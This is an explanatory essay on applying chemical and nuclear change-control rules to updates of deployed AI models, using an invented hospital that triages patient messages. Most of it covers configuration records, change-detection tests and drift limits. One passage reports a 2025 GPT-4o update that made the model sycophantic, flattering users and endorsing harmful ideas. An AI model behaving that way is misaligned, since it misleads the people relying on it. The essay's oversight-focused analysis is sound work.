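# Change control for updates to deployed AI models

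## What change control is and what can change in a deployed AI system

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to decide whether a change to a system already in service may go ahead, and how much checking the change needs first. Nuclear power stations, drug factories, medical device makers and chemical plants all use it. In the chemical industry, where US law has required it since 1992, engineers call it management of change. *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications* (Olsen, 2022) describes its purpose as making sure that a change that fixes one problem does not create another. The operator of an AI model faces the same decision whenever somebody retrains, adjusts or replaces a model that people already rely on.

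*Änderungskontrolle*, from the German state inspectorate Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen, reproduces a formal definition of change control from European guidance on making medicines. Under this definition, qualified people from the relevant disciplines review any intended or actual change that could affect the validated state of a plant, its equipment or a process, and decide what is needed to show that the validated state still holds. Equipment or a process is in a validated state when the manufacturer has demonstrated that it does what it should. The words "or actual" extend the definition to changes that have already happened, which matters for AI models because a supplier can alter a model before its customers know.

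### The steps, in an invented hospital

The running example is an invented hospital that receives 10,000 messages a week from patients. A language model sorts each message into one of four urgency classes (emergency, same day, this week or routine), and nurses answer the most urgent first. A separate alarm searches every message for words on a fixed list, such as "chest pain" or "overdose", and pages a nurse when it finds one, whatever class the model has chosen. The alarm contains no trained model, and it misses emergencies that patients describe in other words. An outside company provides the underlying model and runs it on its own servers. The hospital has trained the model further on past messages and written its instructions. A new version that sorts 1 percent of messages differently changes the handling of 100 messages a week.

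Change control starts from a reference version, which the hospital's nurses and engineers have examined in detail and approved. They compare later changes against it. The version now in service is called the incumbent. It may differ from the reference version, since the hospital may have allowed several small changes since the last detailed examination.

Suppose an engineer now proposes a version, called the candidate, that handles Spanish messages better. The candidate first goes through a screen, a short test (often a form with a few questions) that determines whether it needs a full review, in which specialists assess the change in detail. Someone with authority then approves the candidate, rejects it or sends it back for more work, and the hospital files a record of what changed, who looked at it and the reasons for the decision. *Detailed MOC Guidelines* (MOC is management of change),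 training material from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, recommends that a plant specify what qualifies a reviewer, define which decisions reviewers may make, and keep the documents they used for a set period, such as one to five years.

### Why there is a screen, and how it goes wrong

An organisation may have too many changes to review each one in full. Companies in the process industries handle changes of every size constantly, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. If the invented hospital's system changes 40 times a year, and each full review occupies its only review team for two weeks, a year's changes need 80 weeks of review. Reviewers in that position hold up useful repairs or begin to skim. Skimming may be worse, because the record still shows a completed review. A screen that sends only ten of the 40 changes to full review cuts the work to 20 weeks.

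The US chemical safety rule requires written procedures for managing changes "except replacements in kind", as the engineering handbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes it. This exception acts as a coarse screen for which changes need the procedures. A replacement in kind, or like-for-like replacement, meets the same specification as the original, so what the exception covers depends largely on how one tests whether a replacement meets that specification.

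Screening can fail by missing a change that needs review or by raising a false alarm, so that a harmless change takes up reviewers' time. A miss is hard to recover from because, as Olsen points out, if nobody identifies the need for a review, the review will not happen, and there is no later step at which a specialist might notice. Olsen gives the example of a high-pressure gas system where staff replaced obsolete pressure transmitters with new ones scaled for the same operating range. They assumed the new parts were like-for-like, but the body of the new transmitter had a different pressure rating. The mistake came to light when technicians responded to a series of leaks. A handbook entry on change control, ABS Group's *98*, describes a case with a worse outcome. During an overnight emergency, workers replaced a failed gate valve with a ball valve and skipped the assessment to save time.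 Peroxide trapped inside the ball later decomposed, and the valve ruptured.

False alarms take up staff time and delay changes. If the change is a repair, the fault remains in the deployed system until the review ends. Staff who repeatedly see no problems found in review are likely to start working around the procedure.

Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, argues that any change to a chemical process, however small, should go through the company's standard hazard study rather than a lighter review, and that this may take less than an hour or two for a single component. Companies would then use the screen mainly to decide which specialists look at the change. The argument is persuasive for pipes and pumps, where a small change usually leaves little to study. It applies poorly to AI models if a small change can affect any part of a model's behavior,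 because small changes would then need as much testing as large ones.

Another piece of Olsen's advice applies better to AI systems. Whoever fills in a screening form should record what physical kind of change is being made, rather than whether it could introduce hazards, since they can only guess at that before the review. Using such a form for an AI system requires a list of the kinds of change that can be made to it.

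### The kinds of change

A deployed AI system's configuration is everything that determines its behaviour: the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompts, the documents it can retrieve, the tools it can use, the filters around it, the numerical precision and the software that runs it. Drug makers in the EU already work under a similarly broad rule, quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, which requires changes to a computerised system, "including system configurations", to follow a defined procedure. For AI, *Position* (2026), a paper on capability gains that come from outside the model, argues that these gains are prominent enough to call for a broader range of governance measures.

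| Kind of change | What it involves | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | A different saved set of weights takes the place of the current one | The provider retires the model and supplies its successor |
| Fine-tune | Further training on a narrower set of data or goals alters the weights | Engineers train the model on last year's messages |
| Small add-on weights (LoRA, low-rank adaptation) | Engineers train a small extra set of weights and leave the original ones alone | An add-on for messages to the children's clinic |
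| Reduced numerical precision | Engineers store or compute the numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and adds rounding error | The provider moves the model to cheaper hardware |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions that precede every message change | A new sentence defines "same day" |
| New documents or tools | The model can look up different text or call different programs | The hospital loads a revised triage guideline |
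| New safety filter | A separate check blocks or redirects certain inputs or outputs | The provider starts blocking messages that mention self-harm |
| New serving software | The program that runs the model and groups incoming requests changes | The provider upgrades its servers |

A new prompt, document, filter or server can change what a nurse sees even though the model's weights stay the same. The filter in the hospital example could do real damage, because messages about self-harm are among the most important for the model to receive. Filters can also determine which model answers. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic passes requests to its Claude Fable 5 model through classifiers that flag subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and either refuses flagged requests or sends them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If Anthropic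 adjusted one of those classifiers, some users would get answers from a different model even though neither model had changed.

An operator's control over a change depends largely on who makes it. The hospital controls its own prompt, guidelines and fine-tune, and can hold a candidate back until it has passed. It cannot hold back the provider's changes, and may hear of them late or never. The model's name is a weak guide to whether it has changed. Evertune's *AI Model Tracker*, a vendor's list of releases, records that the Chinese developer DeepSeek retrained its V4-Flash model and released the result on 31 July 2026 at the same price and under the old name with a date attached; the retrained version outperformed the company's larger V4-Pro on coding and agent tasks. According to TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the US standards institute NIST advises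 organisations to review their suppliers' release schedules, patches, updates and change-management practices. This works only as far as the supplier discloses its changes. An operator has to detect any others through its own testing, and review them when they are already live.

### A count of provider updates, 2023 to 2025

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* examines 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers list what is new, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The changelogs date from October 2023 to January 2025, about nine a month across the five companies. The paper sorts the updates into eight types and maps each type to the sources of systemic risk (roughly, harm on the scale of a society) in the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

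By this method, 61.1 percent of updates could raise systemic risk by adding features, increasing capabilities or widening deployment, while only 4.8 percent focused on safety and security. Updated models were also more accurate than the initial releases, by an average of 10.2 percent on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent on mathematical reasoning.

The 61.1 percent is the share of updates that belong to types with the potential to raise risk; nobody measured whether any particular update did so. The count includes product changes as well as model changes. For example, The Future Society lists the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones as an update that should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment, though an app launch need not change a model's weights. The text refers to 143 changelogs and the accompanying figure to 143 model updates, but neither percentage matches a whole number of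 cases out of 143 (87 would be 60.8 percent and 88 would be 61.5), so the percentages are probably based on another total, perhaps of individual entries. The 4.8 percent may understate the safety work of the period, since a developer can include such work in a general update without listing it.

The larger limit is that changelogs contain only what developers chose to announce. On 25 April 2025, three months after the study's window closed, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected it "to be a fairly subtle update". A count of changelogs would have missed it. The study is best read as a record of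 what five developers announced in those sixteen months, and it does not cover how the mix of changes has shifted since.

### Why changes to weights are hard to bound

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's weights towards whatever earns a higher score. According to Louie in *TAI #151*, a seemingly small shift in reward made the model overly agreeable. OpenAI fully rolled back the update, returning to an earlier version. FXStreet adds that the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not flagged it for internal testing and had no specific way to track it.

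The central difficulty in applying change control to AI models is predicting what a change to the weights will affect. An engineer who replaces a valve can usually say which functions the valve affects, because the drawings show where the pipes run. Engineers do get this wrong. In another of ABS Group's cases, a plant installed one oil cooler after another without considering the cooling system as a whole, which was overloaded on the first hot day. But a reviewer with the drawings and a calculator could have found the problem beforehand. No one has a comparable drawing for the weights of a large model. The model uses the same weights for many different inputs, so training meant to change its response to one kind of message can alter its output for any other.

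The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the difficulty to the specification. An ordinary component has a written description of what it must do, whereas a learned component is specified by its training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs between the known cases, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that the response will also fall between the known responses. Mathematical proofs of correct behaviour cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so testing is the main way to check behaviour.

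In the hospital, engineers might fine-tune the model to recognise requests for repeat prescriptions, test it on such requests and find it much improved. The same training might also have moved a message like "my chest feels tight since the new tablets" from emergency to routine, and the description of the change would not show this. The word-based alarm would also miss this message, which does not contain "chest pain". How often updates have such side effects has to be measured.

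One option is to keep such models out of critical work. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a draft annex to its medicines-manufacturing rules that would place AI models under change control and continuous monitoring. The draft also stated that generative models, including large language models, should not be used in critical applications. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that respondents to the consultation favoured allowing them, and that the European Medicines Agency called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reassess the position.

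AI systems in open environments need retraining, according to the National Academies, because they will encounter things that their training data did not contain. A hospital that approved a model once and never updated it would avoid every risk that comes with an update, but the model would go on sorting messages about next year's drugs, whose names were not in its training data.

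## Recording what is deployed and judging whether a replacement is like-for-like

To judge a change, a reviewer needs a written record of what was there before. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires US chemical plants to compile written information about their chemicals, technology and equipment before analysing the hazards. This information includes piping diagrams, materials of construction, safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, and the safety systems. When a change makes any of it out of date, the plant must update it.

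### The configuration record

An AI system's configuration needs the same kind of record. The invented hospital can write down some parts exactly but others only in outline, because the provider runs the model.

| Part of the configuration | What the hospital records | Can the hospital hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Provider, platform and full version identifier | Until the provider retires it |
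| Fine-tune | Identifier, training data and training settings, with a checksum if the hospital holds the weights | Until the provider retires the base model |
| Prompt, guideline and tools | The exact text or version of each | Yes |
| Word-based alarm | The word list and program version | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length and anything else the request specifies | While the provider accepts the setting |
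| Provider's filters and request router | Whatever the provider discloses, with the date | No |
| Precision, hardware and serving software | Whatever the provider discloses, with the date | No |

A checksum is a short code that software computes from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

The prompt belongs in the record, even though anyone can edit it in a minute. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts as specifications of behaviour and recommends keeping them under version control and retesting them whenever the model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, after bad updates or a rogue employee's action.

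The last two rows of the table will always have gaps, which the hospital can partly make up for by recording how the system behaves. On the day a full review ends, the hospital sends a fixed set of messages to the approved system, several times each, and stores every answer. It cannot collect this sample later because the provider may have changed something by then.

### What a pinned version holds constant

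Pinning a model means requesting one exact version by its identifier, instead of a family name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Anthropic states that the weights behind a given identifier do not change. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can still change, and Anthropic tells customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Pinning therefore protects the hospital against new weights, but not against changes to the components at the bottom of its table.

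It also protects only until the version is retired, and what happens then depends on the provider and sometimes on a setting. Microsoft says that an Azure deployment set to "Upgrade when expired" moves to another version when its current one is retired, while one set to "No Auto Upgrade" stops working. Google typically returns an error for a retired identifier. Other providers redirect the request. Chauvin and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which aggregates providers' announcements, includes a notice that requests for Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash would go to version 1.2 from 3 December 2026.

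An error is usually safer than a redirect for a system under change control. The hospital would notice an error within minutes, and nurses could sort messages by hand until a replacement passed review. A redirect would keep the service running with a model that nobody at the hospital has examined.

Notice periods differ between providers. In November 2026 OpenAI was promising at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance required faster action. However, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although its list of retirements does not mark the model as a preview or a specialised variant. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude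 Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Cloud companies that run Claude models themselves set their own dates. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default on Azure, and it reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems.

Sixty days would be enough for the hospital's two-week full review, and for a second attempt if the replacement failed the first. The fine-tune is harder to carry over. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers of its self-serve service will no longer be able to create new fine-tunes. An operator with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would lose it eight days later and could not train a successor through that service. The replacement would then have different base weights and no fine-tune, a far larger change than an operator would expect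 from the retirement notice.

### Detecting an unannounced change

An operator who cannot see the provider's servers has to infer any change to the model from its outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a statistical test with a known false-alarm rate.

The tester picks prompts that resemble the real task and collects completions from the current API (the interface through which customers send requests) and from a reference. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the reference can be a copy running on trusted machines. For a closed model, it can be the same API at an earlier date, so the hospital's stored answers would serve.

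The tester then measures how far apart the samples are. Gao and colleagues line up two completions of the same prompt token by token, a token being a word or part of a word, and count the positions where they match. If *k* is that count on a suitable scale, *p* and *p′* are two completions from the reference, and *q* and *q′* are two from the API, the test statistic is

$$\text{MMD} = \text{average } k(p,p') + \text{average } k(q,q') - 2 \times \text{average } k(p,q)$$

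The maximum mean discrepancy measures how much two samples of completions differ. It adds the rates at which completions match within each sample, then subtracts twice the rate at which they match across the samples. When both samples come from the same model, completions match across the samples about as often as within them, so the statistic is close to zero. If completions match at 60 percent of positions within each sample and at 44 percent across them, the statistic is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

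Whether 0.32 is large depends on how high the statistic can get by chance. To estimate this, Gao and colleagues draw both samples from the reference model, compute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real value exceeds 95 percent of the simulated ones, the tester concludes that the API no longer serves the reference model's distribution of outputs. When the API does still serve that distribution, the test gives a false alarm about one time in 20. A tester who cannot draw more reference samples can instead pool the two samples and randomly split them again many times, though the test may lose some power.

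Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions each, median power was 77.4 percent against models with reduced precision or a watermark (a statistical mark that the provider hides in the text). Power was much lower against one of the mildest changes, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Swaps between models from different families were always detected, but a swap between Llama-3 8B and its successor Llama-3.1 8B was detected only 76 percent of the time.

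Repeating the test detects more changes but also produces more false alarms. If the hospital ran it weekly and the results were independent, two tests in a row would both miss a typical change about 5 percent of the time. The same schedule would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven served something different from the weights Meta had released. The researchers used a stricter threshold of 1 percent and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an unrelated model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of that company's endpoints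 passed. The researchers disclose this connection and have made their code and data public. The results are now two years old, so they are better evidence that the test works than a guide to any provider today.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper way to detect changes to a model. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, but for some inputs two tokens are tied or nearly tied, and a tiny change to the model can make it choose one of them consistently. The method finds such inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It then samples each one 50 times as a reference. Later checks need only three answers from each of five prompts. If a prompt that used to produce different tokens now produces only one, the model has probably changed. On small open models with deliberate alterations, the method scored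 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that used only output text scored 0.61 at that cost.

They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight, including the Together AI redirect. These were inexpensive endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter, so the proportion may not hold for the leading models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs (2025)* describes a method that needs the probabilities behind each token, and reports dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of endpoints.

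The tie test also depends on the temperature parameter, which Anthropic removed from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions already reject non-default temperatures on Anthropic's newer models. The hospital could not run the tie test as designed on those models, but it could still compare longer completions at the default temperature.

A positive result means that the outputs have shifted, but it does not identify the cause. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter outputs through decoding settings, penalties and default prompts, so a difference does not prove that anyone swapped the model. A provider who wanted to hide a swap could also recognise test queries and route them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their test to avoid recognisable query patterns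 for that reason, but it requires an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which the customer of a closed model does not have. The hospital's sensible response to a positive test is to rerun its stored patient messages and check whether any are now assigned to a different urgency class.

### A serving fault with unchanged weights

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September that year. Two of them were in the software that generates text from the model's probabilities and involved no change to the model.

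On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The other fault dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token was occasionally dropped from consideration and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without it, a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.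 The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A configuration record should therefore explain why each odd-looking part is there, because an engineer tidying the code later may otherwise think it is redundant.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A hospital model that outputs only a single urgency class cannot correct a mistake later in its answer.

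A third fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting 16 percent of the model's requests in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One customer could therefore have had poor results for a week while another customer's tests found no problem, so an operator needs to test through its own account and cannot rely on published monitoring.

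### Replacement in kind

The chemical industry's rule for like-for-like replacement owes much to a 1974 accident at Flixborough, in the east of England. That spring, workers at the Nypro chemical plant there found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary bypass pipe, which had bends in it and flexible bellows at each end. The people who fitted the bypass saw it as plumbing that carried the same liquid between the same vessels, and nobody calculated how it would behave under pressure. On 1 June it gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

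In the wording of the US standard, an exempt replacement in kind is one "which satisfies the design specification". For every other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, paragraph (l) of the standard requires the plant to address five matters beforehand:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modification to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
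- who has to authorise it

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up, and update its written information and operating procedures. At Flixborough, the requirement for a technical basis would have obliged the plant to do the missing calculation.

In a letter to the oil company Chevron, OSHA (1996) explained that even an insignificant modification falls under management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. This exemption is therefore only as reliable as the specification used to judge the replacement, as the staff in Olsen's transmitter case found out. The nuclear industry had the same problem, at much greater expense, with the replacement steam generators at San Onofre.

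### Four changes to the hospital's model

To use the rule, the hospital would need a specification that captures everything about the model that matters to patients. A public benchmark score is a poor choice because, as Badagi and colleagues observe, public benchmarks measure general capability and are a weak guide to how a model will behave on a company's own data and under its own constraints. A score on the hospital's own messages would be more relevant, but it is still an average. If the incumbent and the candidate each sort 940 of 1,000 test messages correctly, they may fail on the same 60 messages or on entirely different ones, which would mean they disagree on 120. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when two versions of a Llama model both scored below 10 percent on programming problems, one producing plausible but wrong code and the other gibberish.

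A valve's specification can fit on one page because a few properties determine whether the valve will do its job. Nobody knows which few properties would be enough for a large model, so the only description certain to cover them is its complete configuration. The like-for-like exemption therefore applies to almost nothing but exact copies.

**Identical weights on identical servers.** If a machine fails and the provider replaces it with another of the same type, running the same software and weight files, the replacement can count as like-for-like. The evidence is matching checksums, software versions and settings, followed by a short run of stored messages to catch a faulty installation. If the provider owns the machines, the hospital has to take the provider's word for the match and rely more on the stored messages. The answers may still differ, because servers group requests differently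 as load varies, which slightly changes the arithmetic. The hospital needs to know how much the unchanged system's answers vary between runs before it can interpret any difference.

**Identical weights on new hardware.** Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to what it describes as strict equivalence standards, aiming to give users responses of the same quality on each. That is a reasonable specification for a chat assistant, but the compiler bug arose on only one of the three, and Anthropic's evaluations missed it. The hospital should presume that new hardware is a change, and accept it as like-for-like only if it meets a standard written down in advance. One such standard is that the stored messages change class no more often than they do on the old machines.

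The size of the stored set limits how strong that evidence can be. If none of 300 stored emergencies changes class, the true rate of change among emergencies could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the hospital needs about 3,000 stored emergencies with no changes. The test must also run at realistic load, since the compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes.

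**Reduced precision.** The provider stores the same weights in fewer bits. This should not pass as like-for-like, because rounding slightly changes the weights and the original specification included the precision. That holds even though the version identifier may not change and someone could argue that the model is the same. An equality test that finds no difference would be weak support for an exemption, given how often the test of Gao and colleagues missed the step from 32 to 16 bits. They counted both precisions as legitimate in their audit, which is defensible for deciding whether a provider is honest but too generous for deciding whether patients' messages are still classified the same way. The harm from a given reduction has to be measured, and the change may prove acceptable after review.

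**A "minor" new version.** No evidence available before a review can establish that new weights are like-for-like. The provider labels a version "minor" in relation to its own product line, without having seen the hospital's messages. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models and compare the outputs before switching, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. Neither recommendation would make much sense if the new version were an equivalent part. The hospital has to treat it as a change and address the five matters in paragraph (l), starting with the technical basis. For a closed model, that basis may be little more than a release note, so the hospital has to rely mostly on testing.

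Only the first of the four changes readily qualifies as like-for-like, and it is the one that a customer of a hosted model is least able to verify. The exemption will therefore remove few changes from the hospital's queue, so the screen has to separate harmless updates from dangerous ones.

### Drift from the reference version

Suppose the hospital allows any update that changes no more than 2 percent of decisions compared with the incumbent. Ten updates arrive over two years, and each changes 1 percent. All ten pass. If each affects a random 1 percent of messages and none reverses an earlier change, the share that the system now handles differently is

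$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.0956$$

or about 956 of the 10,000 messages that arrive each week. If no two updates touched the same messages the figure would be 10 percent; if later updates undid earlier ones it would be lower. Nobody has approved a change of that size, and no record of a single update would reveal it.

Comparing each candidate with the reference version reveals the accumulated drift. The difference is 1.99 percent after two updates, just inside the limit, and 2.97 percent after three. The third update therefore goes to full review, and if the reviewers approve it, that version becomes the new reference. Comparing each candidate with the incumbent is still useful for finding what the latest update changed. Some of the drift will be improvement, so crossing the limit should trigger a review rather than an automatic rejection.

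The hospital should also count the changes separately for each urgency class. Suppose 500 of the weekly messages are emergencies. An update that changes 100 decisions in total could stay well within the limit and still move 20 emergencies to a lower class. Ten such updates, each affecting different messages, would downgrade 200 of the 500 emergencies.

Changes accumulate in chemical plants too. Under the US standard, a plant must update and revalidate its hazard analysis at least every five years to make sure it still matches the process, and OSHA told Chevron that a plant may have to do so sooner if it has modified a facility more than slightly. Five years is far too long for a hosted model. Anthropic's published retirement dates guarantee its current models about a year of service from release, so several generations could pass between reviews. A measured limit on drift, with a yearly review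 as a backstop, would suit the hospital better.

Because models are retired quickly, the hospital may also have no reference version left to run. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights but does not yet offer public access to old models. The hospital may have only the answers it stored at the last full review, which cover only the messages it chose at the time. For a message about a drug that came onto the market later, there is no reference answer, and a nurse has to decide which class is right.

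## Screening for new failure modes: the nuclear rule and the San Onofre case

Because the like-for-like exemption covers little beyond exact copies, almost every update to an AI model has to go through the screen. The US nuclear industry has used a screen since 1962. It comes from 10 CFR 50.59, the federal regulation that determines when the company running a reactor may change the plant without first getting approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

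Each reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and the accidents the plant must withstand, with calculations of how the plant would respond. The NRC relies on this report when it licenses the reactor, and the company must keep it up to date. Section 50.59 allows the company to depart from the report as long as the departure does not undermine the reasons for granting the licence.

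The NRC approves a change by amending the plant's licence. It gives public notice of the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff document why they approved or refused the request. Few changes need an amendment. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), companies carried out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or some 49,000 across the country. On those figures, about one screening in 95 led to an evaluation, and even then an amendment might not be necessary.

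### The stages of the rule

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of an industry handbook known as NEI 96-07, the company first determines that a proposed change is safe and effective. It then applies the rule to decide whether the change needs an amendment. The rule therefore determines who must approve a change, and a company that needs no approval still has to meet every other safety requirement.

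The company first checks whether section 50.59 applies. The section does not cover changes to security and emergency plans, which have their own rules, or maintenance that returns equipment to its designed condition, including fitting an identical part. If the change requires new technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, the company needs a licence amendment for those whatever else it finds.

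The next step is to screen out modifications that don't count as a "change." eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text as of 9 July 2026, defines a change as a modification that affects one of three things: a function in the plant's design, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New paint in a corridor affects none of them. A slower motor on an emergency valve affects how the plant performs a safety function, so it goes on to the next step. A company that recalculates the strength of its pipes by a new method may also have made a change, even if it leaves the pipes alone, because it has altered an evaluation.

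The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that a change with no effect on any of these cannot meet the criteria for requiring NRC approval, so companies should not spend resources evaluating it. This reasoning is sound if the company knows what the change affects.

Changes that do have such an effect require a written evaluation against eight criteria. The table lists the criteria in plain words, each with a matching question for the invented hospital. For the hospital, an "accident" is a patient coming to harm because nobody read an emergency message in time, and a "malfunction" is an error by the model.

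| Criterion | A reactor company needs approval if the change would | Matching question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | Will more emergencies go unread for hours? |
| (ii) | Make a known malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Will the model choose the wrong class more often? |
| (iii) | Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | Will patients whose emergencies go unread suffer greater harm? |
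| (iv) | Make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse | Will a wrong class delay a patient for longer? |
| (v) | Create the possibility of an accident of a different type | Could patients come to harm in some other way, such as receiving another patient's reply? |
| (vi) | Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Could an error by the model do something new, such as leave a message in no queue? |
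| (vii) | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Will the system exceed a fixed limit, such as the longest an emergency may wait, or will somebody move the limit? |
| (viii) | Depart from the method of evaluation in the safety report | Will the hospital judge the model by a different test from the one in the full review? |

A change that meets any one criterion requires an amendment. If the company finds that none applies, it must write down why, keep its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

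In criteria (iii) and (iv), "consequences" means radiation dose. The barriers in criterion (vii) are mainly the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's coolant system and the containment building. A company needs approval even to make a barrier's limit stricter, because the NRC regards any alteration to these limits as a fundamental change to the design. The hospital could likewise prevent the team that proposes an update from adjusting the pass marks for that update.

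### A new type of accident and a new result of a malfunction

Criteria (v) and (vi) deal with failures that nobody considered when the plant was licensed. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the present criteria, limits accidents of a different type to those that are credible under the assumptions already in the safety report, such as a single random equipment failure or a loss of outside power. An accident that would need several independent failures to happen together does not count as created by the change. A new cause of a known accident does not make the accident a different type either, but the company must consider whether the new cause makes the accident more frequent.

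Until 1999 the rule treated malfunctions the same way as accidents, so a company needed approval if a change might create a malfunction "of a different type". Suppose a company replaced an air-operated valve with a motor-operated one. The new valve could fail because its motor burned out, which could not happen to the old valve. Read literally, the rule required the NRC's approval for this, even if the safety report already showed that the plant could cope with the valve staying shut.

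When it proposed the new rule, the NRC (1998) replaced "of a different type" with "with a different result". In licensing reviews, its staff generally assumed that a piece of equipment had failed and examined how the plant performed, focusing on the result of the failure rather than its cause. If a new failure mode leads to a result that the staff have already examined, another review would add little. Industry guidance had already interpreted the old wording as referring to results. The NRC did not accept that the old wording allowed this interpretation, but it agreed with the reasoning.

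One commenter wanted the same substitution for accidents. The NRC declined because allowing a new type of accident without approval appeared inconsistent with another regulation, on licence amendments that involve significant hazards. Criteria (v) and (vi) therefore differ partly for engineering reasons and partly to keep the two regulations consistent.

The NRC's 1998 proposal limited when a company judging failures by their results can claim that a safety report covers every possible failure of a system because it assumes that the whole system fails. The company has to consider the level at which it is making the change. If the report treats two cooling systems as independent, for example, and the company adds a pipe joining them, a fault might now disable both. The company also needs some assurance that operators can detect the failure and that it has no side effects, such as electrical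 interference with other equipment. The NRC drew these conditions partly from its guidance on replacing analogue equipment with digital equipment.

At the hospital, a new kind of model error does not always produce a new result. The full review accounted for the model sometimes putting an emergency in the routine queue, where a nurse would find it late. If a candidate makes this mistake because it confuses a new drug's name with a request for a repeat prescription, the failure mode is new but the result is the same. The hospital then needs to know whether that result will happen more often, which is criterion (ii). If the candidate instead sometimes answers "urgent", which is not one of the four classes, and the software discards the message, nobody reads it. That result is new and calls for a full review even if it is rare.

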